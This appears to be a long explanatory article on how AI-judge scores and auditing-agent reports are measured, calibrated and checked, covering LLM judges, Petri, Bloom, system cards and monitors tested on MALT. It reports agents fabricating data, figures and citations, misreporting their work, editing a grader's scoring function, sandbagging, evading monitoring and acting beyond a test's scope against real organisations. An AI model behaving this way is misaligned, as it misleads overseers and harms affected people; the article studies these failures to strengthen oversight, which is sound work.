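He measured the ratings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is also the discrimination measure in Kim and colleagues' study of score ranges. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good item outscores a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. If three good explanations get 5, 4 and 4 and two bad ones get 4 and 2, the good explanation scores higher in four of the six pairs and ties in two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

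| Judge | Asked whether the reasons were true | Asked whether acting on them would work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

In both columns, an explanation counts as good if it could get the request approved. A true reason can still be useless advice, so the first column doesn't show that the judges were wrong about the reasons. But they weren't good at judging truth either. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for truth, and these ratings were barely related to whether an explanation named a rule that had caused the refusal (0.54 to 0.56).

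The wording alone could not have shown which judge was good. Qwen3.8 27B was also given the better question, but its ratings were still weak, which Arunkumar could tell only by having an exact answer key. Other questions in the prompt can also affect a rating. GPT-6 Luna's rating of overall quality reached 0.94 when it came right after the question about acting on the explanation, but 0.89 when it was the only rating requested.

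The answer key is generous, because it counts an explanation as good if any change to the named facts would work, even one the explanation doesn't suggest. When three small models had to say what the person should change, their advice worked as written in only 59% to 64% of the cases the key counted as good. A high AUROC also doesn't mean the ratings are calibrated, because AUROC depends only on their order. Adding 10 to every rating from GPT-6 Luna would leave its AUROC at 0.97. A builder who wants to act on ratings of 4 and above has to measure how often explanations with those ratings are good, when good explanations are as common as they are in practice.

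### Qualities with no answer key

Some qualities can't be computed from rules or looked up in a record. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from weaker ones, using experienced researchers' preferences as the reference.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers per proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of others only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Revised preferences that a researcher felt strongly confident about matched those of people outside the discussion 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point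 scale, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested, agreed with the labels on 60% of these pairs. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 92} = 0.051$, so the 95% interval runs from about 50%, which is chance, to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals and one unusual proposal can affect up to ten pairs. Picking the best of 19 models also biases the result upward. If all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would have been about 60% on average.

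Still, Fable 5 doesn't seem to have been just guessing. Its agreement with the labels rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and by as much when it scored the proposals one at a time. It agreed with 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. That implies it agreed with only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Judging by the models' written justifications, this may be because they favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, against the rubric's instructions.

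The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance, the lowest at about 41%. On 92 pairs, a score must fall below about 40% before guessing is an unlikely explanation, so small differences between models near 50% mean little.

The human figure, 77%, is also an estimate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers outside the labeller's discussion and checked which was higher. They could do this for 85 pairs, excluding ties, which gives an interval of roughly 68% to 86%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

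In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. A co-author replied that a fairer conclusion might compare the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. *TASTE* also deliberately uses pairs of proposals that are unusually clear cases, so neither 60% nor 77% applies to proposals of similar quality.

Without an answer key, a report can claim at most that its scores agree with those of a particular group of people. Baig and colleagues looked at why the researchers disagreed. In about a third of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know of earlier work, and better labelling could fix much of that. In 44%, the researchers expected different results or cared about different things, so even the most careful labelling won't produce a single right answer.

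When someone can carry out the research, its results can replace opinions. Baig and colleagues point to other studies that measure research judgement by citations, publication or the outcome of experiments. Research on the risks of future systems often has no such result to check judgements against.

### What to print beside a score

A reader can't tell from "9.3%" whether someone counted, estimated or invented it. The warranty builder's report could print this line:

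> An estimated 9.3% of replies gave a wrong end date (95% interval 5.1% to 13.6%), based on the judge's yes/no verdicts and corrected for its known errors. The judge scored 2,000 of the 2,030 replies; the other 30 were left unscored because evidence was missing. In a calibration set of 300 replies that a person checked against full records, the judge flagged 80 of 100 wrong dates and passed 190 of 200 right ones. The judge was [model name and version], using prompt version 4, and was run on 12 November 2026.

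The first part states what kind of number this is. The interval doesn't account for unscored replies, but readers can use their count to work out the bounds for the full set, as described earlier. The calibration results appear as counts so that anyone can recompute the correction or try a different false-alarm rate.

The judge's version belongs in the report because error rates apply to one model with one prompt. At MagicSchool, a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The products hadn't become worse, but the team had to investigate to be sure. A builder can keep the calibration set and rerun the judge on it whenever the model or prompt changes.

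Google's guidance covers part of this. Lagonsin reports that Google recommends scoring the same output repeatedly to measure the variation, comparing the judge with human experts using chance-corrected measures, and using several judges. The comparison with experts would supply the calibration results in the line above. Google also suggests that agreement between models can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. This works as a warning when the models start to disagree, but it can't replace the labels, because models can make the same error.

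The US standards agency NIST is more concerned with the interval. *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary of the agency's February 2026 report on evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. Fable 5's 60% is its result on 92 pairs, while the interval of 50% to 70% estimates how it would do on other pairs of the same kind. NIST recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. For small benchmarks taken by many language models, it suggests a statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency in a language model's answers to the same question. The warranty report should disclose its assumption that the judge makes errors on new replies at the same rates as on the 300 checked ones.

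The same line works for an uncalibrated score. For the 87 from the first section, it would read: "Factual accuracy: 87 out of 100, the judge's impression without the source documents. Calibration set: none. Interval: unknown."

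## Checking the numbers in reports written by auditing agents

The printed line for the warranty judge covers a single result, whereas an auditing agent's report can contain dozens of counts, rates, effect sizes and p-values. The agent may have computed some of them and made up others. An invented p-value is harder to spot than an invented score, because most readers assume that a p-value came from a statistical test.

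### A meta-analysis with invented inputs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 tasks based on published research. Eight combinations of a model and its agent software each attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs. In each run, the agent had to plan a study, carry it out and write a paper about it.

One agent, running the model MiniMax M3, attempted a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies into one estimate. It needed the average weight gain in each group of each trial. For one source, its web tool returned a message saying that the figures were in image-based tables it couldn't read, and that it could not "fabricate or estimate these numbers". The agent put numbers into its script anyway. For one trial, it assumed in a code comment that the control group gained about 2,800 g, and it filled in group averages from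 assumed baselines and verbal descriptions of the results.

The script used these averages to calculate Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The agent reported an effect of +0.29 at a dose of 5%, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.94. At 15%, it reported −2.55 with a p-value of 0.047. A reader would conclude that the high dose reduces weight gain.

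Results like these can be worthless even if the arithmetic is perfect. Suppose a trial had 20 animals per group, and its text says only that the treated animals gained about 2% less. An agent assumes averages of 2,800 g and 2,744 g and a standard deviation $s$ of 100 g. The formula is

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2 - 2) - 1}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

and it gives −0.55, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 0.08. If the agent assumes a standard deviation of 50 g instead, the effect is −1.10 and the interval runs from −1.76 to −0.43. The harm has become statistically significant because the agent guessed a different number.

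Both intervals are calculated correctly from the numbers entered. They allow for chance differences between animals, but not for the possibility that nobody measured the averages or the standard deviation. Their width depends mostly on the group sizes, which may be real, so they look like intervals from a real trial of that size.

Fei and colleagues note that the agent used properly reported values for some groups and openly called the step a "reconstruction". They place the case on the border between fabricating results and circular validation, where an agent tests a claim on data it generated itself. Careful meta-analysts sometimes fill in missing values too, but they list those values and test how much the result depends on them. Here, the conclusion about dose still rests on made-up data.

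### How often agents fabricate results

The study's own table lists fabricated results in 125 of the 800 runs (15.6%), although the same caveat describes them as "empirically rare". They are rare only compared with the other failures. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its work and then delivered its conclusion without fixing it. Fabrication varied by model, from 3 runs in 100 each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 36 in 100 for Qwen3.7 Max. MiniMax M3 fabricated results in 19 of 100.

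These counts come from Claude Opus 5, which judged each run as an agent with access to the run's files. Fei and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 50 runs. About 85% of the failures it reported matched the experts' labels, and it found about 81% of the failures the experts had labelled. These figures combine 45 kinds of failure, so the judge's error rate for fabricated results is unknown.

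The judge may also have reported doubtful problems to fill a quota, which would inflate the counts. It was told to report 25 to 40 problems per run, and a program normally rejected any write-up with fewer than 28. Favouritism may also have affected the counts, since the two models with the fewest fabrications belong to the judge's own family. It can't explain the whole range, though, because GPT-5 mini and GLM-5.2 had only 6 fabrications each. The 15.6% is therefore a rough estimate.

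### Comparing a report with the agent's files

In other runs, the agent's own files contradicted its report. An agent running GPT-5 mini reported that removing half the connections in a small neural network cut the network's energy use to about 596 picojoules. The agent's results file lists 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the change. The agent had halved the figure while writing the report, with no computation to support it.

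An agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its paper that, as a robustness check, it had catalogued 30 items from one historical text and 14 from another. Its code contains no such catalogue, only 10 and 11 features that the agent had scored itself. An automated grader that didn't compare the paper with the code gave the work full marks.

A checker therefore needs the files. When Fei and colleagues gave a model only the transcript and a single call, it found 63.5% of the failures that experts had labelled, while a judge that could open the files and run code found about 81%. The judge with file access also had a more detailed rubric, so access may not explain the whole difference.

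An agent's closing summary is a poor substitute for its files. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 coding sessions. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven, so a reader could rarely have worked out which action produced a given number.

The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead of the log. An auditing agent might similarly report the number of transcripts it had planned to read instead of the number it actually read, but the study compared types of action, not figures.

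Asking another model to check the claims against the log didn't work well either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of a model's verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they found unsupported and rejected 7 of the 36 they found supported, so its agreement with their coding was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.19). Simple matching rules had failed to settle these claims, so they were probably harder than average. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

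### A thousand pages of analysis

People can't read everything that auditing agents write. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) reported on an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the records and pick out passages for people to inspect.

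The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but the passages were hard to interpret without their context, and the agents' write-ups often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators therefore had to defer substantially to the agents.

The investigators discovered some errors only after a while. One agent left out a large amount of data when making an early draft of a figure. Another reported confabulated differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators don't describe any error as an invented number. Leaving out data would have affected what the draft figure showed, but that is an error of omission. They don't say whether the confabulated differences included any numbers.

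Some errors were matters of judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one write-up didn't make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it gave malicious code an innocent-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose, but they noticed no specific case of lying.

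Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say a similar investigation wouldn't have been feasible without AI in the time they had.

Spot checks are a weak safeguard when errors are few. Suppose a report contains 200 figures, 5 of them invented, and a person checks 20 at random. The chance that the person picks none of the invented ones is

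$$\frac{180}{200} \times \frac{179}{199} \times \frac{178}{198} \times \frac{177}{197} \times \frac{176}{196} = 0.59$$

so the check will usually find nothing. Software can apply a few simple rules to all 200 figures, which leaves people free to examine the ones that matter most.

### Allowing numbers only from tool calls

The first rule is that the language model may not write a number itself. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (Amirabgir, Ferrario and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for engineers who make phototransistors, a kind of light sensor. When an engineer asks what gain (amplification) a manufacturing recipe will produce, the language model interprets the question and calls a statistical model to calculate the answer. The language model never generates a gain value, and the assistant shows where each number came from.

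An auditing agent can work the same way. It writes a named placeholder where a number belongs, and software inserts the stored result of a tool call. If the agent types a number directly into the text, the software sends the draft back.

The meta-analysis would have passed this test, since its effect sizes came from a script that really ran. The rule therefore has to cover the script's inputs too. A program can list every constant typed into the code, and the agent must then link each one to a source or declare it an assumption.

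Even when a number's inputs aren't suspicious, the code that reports it may not have computed it. One agent in Fei and colleagues' study had to search for the best design of a quantum error-correction scheme. By default, its program printed a stored answer, and the search ran only if someone turned on a setting that the evaluation left off. The answer may have come from a real search in an earlier session, but the submitted run didn't produce it.

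### Keeping a provenance record

The second step is to keep a provenance record for every figure. For a rate in an audit, the record should include the tool call, the script version, a hash of the data file, the filters applied and the number of items counted. If the computation involved chance, the record should also include the random seed.

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) proposes records of this kind for scientific papers written with AI. The system labels each claim as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing information. A later edit can't turn an assumption into a fact without a new classification. This would have helped with the meta-analysis, where a confidence interval concealed that the weight gains were assumed. A person decides whether to accept the model's labels.

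Software should write the record while the agent works, because an agent that fills it in afterwards can invent sources as easily as numbers. In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, the agent presented several sustainability ratings for Volkswagen and cited a page on the company's website as the primary source. It had never fetched that page. A program could have caught this by comparing the cited address with the log of retrieved pages.

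### Recomputing figures from the raw data

A provenance record shows which script produced a number, but the script may contain a mistake. One agent in the same study measured the error of a weather forecast on a grid of 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes. When averaging the squared errors, it divided by the number of latitudes instead of the number of longitudes. This made the result too large by a factor of $\sqrt{240/121} = 1.41$, so the agent reported an error of 37.9 metres when the correct figure was about 26.9.

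Rerunning the script would give 37.9 every time. To find the mistake, someone has to write a second program from the definition of the measure, without copying the first. The agent had no obvious reason to suspect a problem, because the bug inflated every forecast's error equally and didn't affect the comparisons between them.

A reader without the data can at least check whether the figures in a report fit together. The meta-analysis gives an effect of +0.29 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.94, but the middle of that interval is 0.435. This isn't proof of an error, because some methods produce lopsided intervals, but it is a good reason to ask which method the agent used. Such checks can't detect invented inputs, since a correct calculation gives consistent results whatever numbers go in.

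### Blocking figures without a source

The last rule is that a figure without a record can't appear in the finished report. In *Paper Pilot*, a claim with no evidence fails an approval step, and the person responsible for the paper must supply evidence, change the claim or reject it. Jha and colleagues compared drafts written under condensed versions of these rules with drafts written under an ordinary prompt, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. They report results in the same direction as their main experiment, in which the rules stopped the models from fabricating citations.

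The test was small, and its authors call it preliminary. They made up the datasets so they would know exactly which numbers a draft could contain. A program scored the drafts, which avoids relying on another LLM judge, but such a program can miss an invented number that happens to match a permitted one. The models tested are older than those now in use.

The "gate" in this test was a set of instructions in the prompt, so the models could still break the rules. Software that extracts every figure and looks for a record of it would be stricter, because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. It should also look for phrases such as "most" and "nearly half", or an agent could avoid the block by writing the same unsupported claim in words.

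In the main experiment, the models wrote about six subtopics using four real papers, and the prompt required at least one citation for each subtopic. None of the papers covered the last two subtopics. Under the ordinary prompt, the models fabricated up to 25% of their citations and never pointed out that evidence was missing. The rules told them to mark such gaps with a placeholder, which served the same purpose as a judge's option to abstain. Under these rules, the models marked the gaps and fabricated no citations in 45 drafts.

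### Real computations on the wrong data

A figure can pass all four checks and still be misleading. One agent studied how closely agencies agree when they rate companies on sustainability. It had 17 ratings of five companies, and some pairs of agencies had only two companies in common. The agent reported correlations of exactly 1 or −1 for several of these pairs. With only two companies, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless an agency gave both the same rating, so these results don't show how closely the agencies agree. Yet the data were real, and anyone who repeated the calculation would get the same answer.

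The draft figure in the Hugging Face investigation had a similar weakness. Its provenance record would have led to a real script and data file, and a second program using the same file would have produced the same result, so someone had to notice that data were missing. Provenance records should therefore give the number of items behind each figure, and a person should compare that number with a count from outside the agent's files.

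A link to its source lets a person check a prediction but doesn't make it accurate, and the same is true of a quotation behind a rubric score. In the phototransistor data, about half the variation in gain was between production runs, and a recipe can't explain differences between runs that used the same one. Amirabgir and colleagues describe their model's accuracy on new runs as modest and attach an uncertainty estimate to its predictions.

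### A ledger for five numbers

Suppose an auditing agent uses the calibrated warranty judge to review a month of conversations and drafts this summary:

> The audit covered 1,840 warranty conversations from November. The assistant gave a wrong end date in 15% of them. Wrong dates were 2.5 times as common for purchases made before 2025 (p = 0.003). Each wrong date cost the customer $38 on average.

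The builder enters the five figures in a ledger and marks each as "traced", "recomputed", "estimated" or "unsupported". A traced figure has a record that leads to the tool output containing it. A recomputed figure is one that a separate program also got from the raw data. An estimated figure depends on a judgement or a sample with known error rates, and an unsupported figure is not based on any measurement.

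| Figure | What the builder finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1,840 conversations | The export log lists 1,840 different conversation numbers | Traced |
| 15% | The judge flagged 276 of the 1,840 | Estimated |
| 2.5 times | A second script finds flags on 155 of 620 earlier purchases and 121 of 1,220 later ones | Recomputed |
| p = 0.003 | The log contains no statistical test | Unsupported |
| $38 | The agent typed 38 into a script as an assumed cost | Unsupported |

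The first figure is traced, and the agent counted its file correctly, but the file was incomplete because the November export had stopped on the 24th. The company's chat system shows 2,300 warranty conversations for the month, and a reader can detect the error only by comparing the agent's figure with that outside count.

The 15% is the share of conversations the judge flagged. Correcting for the judge's known errors, as in the previous section, gives an estimated 13.3% of conversations with wrong dates (95% interval: 9.0% to 17.7%).

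The figure of 2.5 is correct for flags but not for wrong dates. The judge flagged 25% of the conversations about earlier purchases and 9.9% of those about later ones. If the false-alarm rate were 5% in both groups, wrong dates would be about 4 times as common for earlier purchases ((25 − 5)/(9.9 − 5)). But the ratio would be 3.2 if the rate were 3% and nearly 9 if it were 8%. The calibration set is too small to rule out either rate, so the builder prints the flag counts and leaves out the ratio.

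The agent made up the p-value, but the builder can calculate one from the same counts. A standard test of two proportions gives about $10^{-17}$. The agent was right that the difference is significant, even though its p-value was wrong. The builder can't replace the $38 with a calculated figure, because nobody has collected data on what the errors cost.

The corrected summary reads:

> The audit covered 1,840 of November's 2,300 warranty conversations, because the export stopped on the 24th. After correction for the judge's known errors, an estimated 13.3% of the 1,840 contained a wrong end date (95% interval 9.0% to 17.7%). The judge flagged 155 of 620 conversations about purchases made before 2025 and 121 of 1,220 about later purchases (p < 0.001). The cost to customers is unknown.

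## Effects on model rankings and safety evaluations

Suppose the company from the warranty audit now compares two assistants on 10,000 answers each, using the judge from the first section, which never receives the documents. One assistant averages 87 for factual accuracy and the other 84. The company requires an average of 85, so it accepts the first and rejects the second. If the scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.2 points, so chance can't explain it. But the judge had nothing to check the answers against, so its scores don't measure accuracy however many are averaged, and the first assistant may simply write more fluently.

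### A ranking that the criteria don't explain

A judge can also have the evidence and a rubric but give an overall verdict that doesn't follow from the rubric. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult user requests with a baseline model's answers. In the study, the judge compared each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall. Each of the six verdicts had five levels, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, which the researchers converted to scores from 1 to 5.

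If the overall verdict follows from the criteria, a formula should be able to predict it from the five criterion scores. The researchers fitted

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall score in comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight of that criterion and $\varepsilon_i$ is what the formula gets wrong. They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores and kept whichever fitted better. The unexplained share is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the overall scores.

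| Judge | Variance in the overall verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ 32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ 32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues put the average unexplained variance at about 55%. Some of this may reflect good judgement. The prompt told the judge to consider how much each criterion matters for the kind of request, while the formula uses the same weights for every request. A judge that gave more weight to correctness in maths and to style in poetry would therefore leave some variance unexplained, though hardly as much as 90%.

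A good fit wouldn't prove much either, because a judge that picked a winner first and copied that verdict into all five criteria would fit the formula perfectly. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, which suggests something similar may have happened. Five scores that move together give a reader little more information than one. The judges were small or old models, and current ones may follow a rubric more closely.

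The published ranking shows none of this. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into wins and losses, counts a strong preference three times, and fits a Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each competitor a single rating $R$, on the Elo scale familiar from chess, such that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Counting each strong preference three times can reverse a result. A model with 10 strong wins and 25 narrow losses is scored as having 30 wins and 25 losses, a win rate of 55%, although it lost most of its comparisons. Its place in the ranking is then justified only if the judge's distinction between strong and narrow preferences is meaningful.

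A single rating also can't represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the three models get equal ratings, which imply a 50% win rate in every match. Arena-Hard Auto compares each model only with a baseline, so its results would never show the cycle.

After the conversion, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. The ranking method does hide the uncertainty in the verdicts, as Feuer and colleagues conclude, but the near-perfect fit is weak evidence of how much damage this does. If the unexplained parts of 500 verdicts were independent noise, averaging would divide their variance by 500, and the fit would improve because most of the noise had canceled out. Averaging would not remove an unstated preference for long answers, yet the fit could still be excellent because all the criteria rise and fall together. The version with squares and products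 of the criteria has 21 coefficients, so it can exactly match any set of ratings for up to 21 models.

When the software can't extract an answer from the judge's output, it records a verdict of "no preference", which moves the model towards a tie with the baseline.

### How Petri and Bloom turn transcripts into ratings

Safety researchers also use judges to rate how models behave. Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. An auditor model simulates a scenario and converses with the model under test. According to Anthropic, a judge then scores each conversation on several dimensions and picks out the most concerning transcripts for people to read. The first version came with a pilot that tested 14 models using 111 short scenario instructions, covering behaviour such as deception and sycophancy.

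The current version, Petri 3.0, belongs to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that no AI company controls it. Models often detect that a test is artificial, so an add-on called Dish can run the tests with a model's real system prompt and the software it is deployed with. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it to test whether models sabotage AI research.

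Petri 3.0 also includes Bloom, which measures one chosen behaviour in depth. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe its four stages in *Bloom*. In the first, a model studies a description of the behaviour. The second generates scenarios that might provoke it, and the third runs them with the model under test. In the fourth, a judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it contains. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

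The researchers checked the ratings against their own labels for 40 transcripts. Of 11 judges, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with these labels (0.86, with a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.93), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.75). The transcripts cover 12 behaviours, and three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to show how well the judge rates any one of them. The researchers had also adjusted the prompts to fix these two models' mistakes, and they acknowledge that this probably helped both models.

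A judge that scored every transcript two points too high could keep its 0.86 correlation while its elicitation rate rose sharply, because transcripts that deserved a 5 or 6 would now count. Gupta and colleagues therefore grouped the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. This supports using a threshold better than the correlation does, but there were too few transcripts to estimate error rates.

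The researchers' best test used models with known behaviour. They instructed models to display ten quirks, and a judge that couldn't see the instructions rated these models and the same models without the instructions. The ratings separated the two versions for nine quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

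The ratings also depend on the auditor, the model that conducts the conversation. For one quirk, a tendency to become increasingly peppy, the quirky and ordinary versions scored about 6 points apart with most auditors but only 1 point apart with GPT-5. A low rating can therefore mean either that the model behaves well or that the auditor failed to draw out its bad behavior.

An auditor can also raise the rating. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) rewarded an auditor for transcripts that earned a high Petri-derived concern score. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, for instance by pressing the model under test to confess. Ordinary Petri runs don't train the auditor this way, but the experiment shows that a concern score can rise without any change in the model under test.

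### Ratings and counts in system cards

Developers publish a system card with each new model to report how they tested it, and ratings now support some of the card's main claims. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. A few weeks later, it described Claude Mythos 5.1 as "a slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour in the same kind of audit.

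*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a mean of about 1.4 out of 10 for misaligned behaviour. That mean could arise if 40% of transcripts scored 2 and the rest scored 1, or if 4.4% scored 10 and the rest scored 1. A model with the second set of scores would be far more dangerous. Readers need the distribution, or at least the number of high scores, to tell the two cases apart.

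Reporting the share above a threshold avoids this problem but creates another, because the result looks like a count of events. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The model scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A 6 means the readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made.

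This means that a judge scored 43% of transcripts 6 or higher, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the model changed its behaviour in 43% of tests. If another 10% of transcripts scored exactly 5, a judge that was one point more generous would report 53%. The card also gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, as cheema objects.

By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) contains a count. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Someone had to decide what was out of scope, but another person can check the nine transcripts for the actions. The interval is wide, from 11% to 35%, because there were few runs, and the rate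 applies only to that test. The 21% and the 43% measure different things in different ways, so they can't be compared.

Many published rates lie between the two. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reports that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. These are specific acts, such as merging code without permission, but judges built for the purpose flagged them. If the judges wrongly flagged 1% of sessions for one of these behaviors, false alarms would make up about half of its reported rate.

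Failure counts also have limits. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Ratings can also be part of a broader argument about safety. As one step in its argument, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the company's alignment assessment to conclude that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is unlikely. Such an assessment includes much besides ratings. The contents of the Mythos Preview card, for example, list reports from staff who tried the model, reviews of its training, and tests by outside groups. The ratings therefore matter most where these other sources are weak, as with behaviour too rare for staff to have encountered.

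### Setting the threshold on known cases

A threshold means more when researchers set it using transcripts with known labels. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a monitor (a judge that looks for misbehaviour) scores each transcript from 0 to 1. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of runs in which the agent did only its assigned task. With 1,000 such runs, they would choose the score that 50 of them exceed. If that score were 0.31, it wouldn't need to be a real probability, because the false-alarm rate comes from counting the flagged runs.

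METR also published *MALT* (2025), a set of labelled transcripts for testing monitors. It contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the runs and found that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 contained at least one behaviour of interest. The main behaviours are reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, where it deliberately does badly. METR presumed the other 8,229 runs harmless but estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. That is more than the 5% false-alarm rate under study, so METR tested monitors only on the reviewed runs. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs.

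Hall and Thompson (2026) reran these tests for the newsletter Free Systems in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. They used GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one run that every model caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems. It found that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every answer passed.

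The sandbagging result probably overstates how well the auditors perform. METR found no natural cases, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model remove references to the instructions from its reasoning. METR notes that these examples are often obvious and that some sandbagging leaves no trace in a transcript. Judges that read one transcript at a time also miss failures visible only across several, a problem that *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) tries to solve.

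Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the logs. The researchers suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. These refusals were visible, unlike those that software silently left out of the Portuguese safety scores.

A model swap is harder to notice than a refusal. In *How good are slop vestigators*, a test of AI investigators, Fable 5.1 refused every request. Opus 5 had the best average score, 51.5%, but it switched to the older Opus 4.8 during two of three half-hour runs and all three two-hour runs. Opus 4.8 averaged 45.9% on its own. The 51.5% therefore comes from a mixture of two models, and an error rate measured this way might not apply to either.

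### False alarms at scale

According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, the rerun implies 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio would occur if about 3% to 4% of logs contained misbehaviour. Two in five flags would be correct, a rate that a team of reviewers could tolerate. But if only 1 log in 1,000 contained misbehaviour, a million logs would produce about 50,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 catches.

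*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. If Claude had wrongly flagged 5% of those, people would have had 460,000 false alarms to read.

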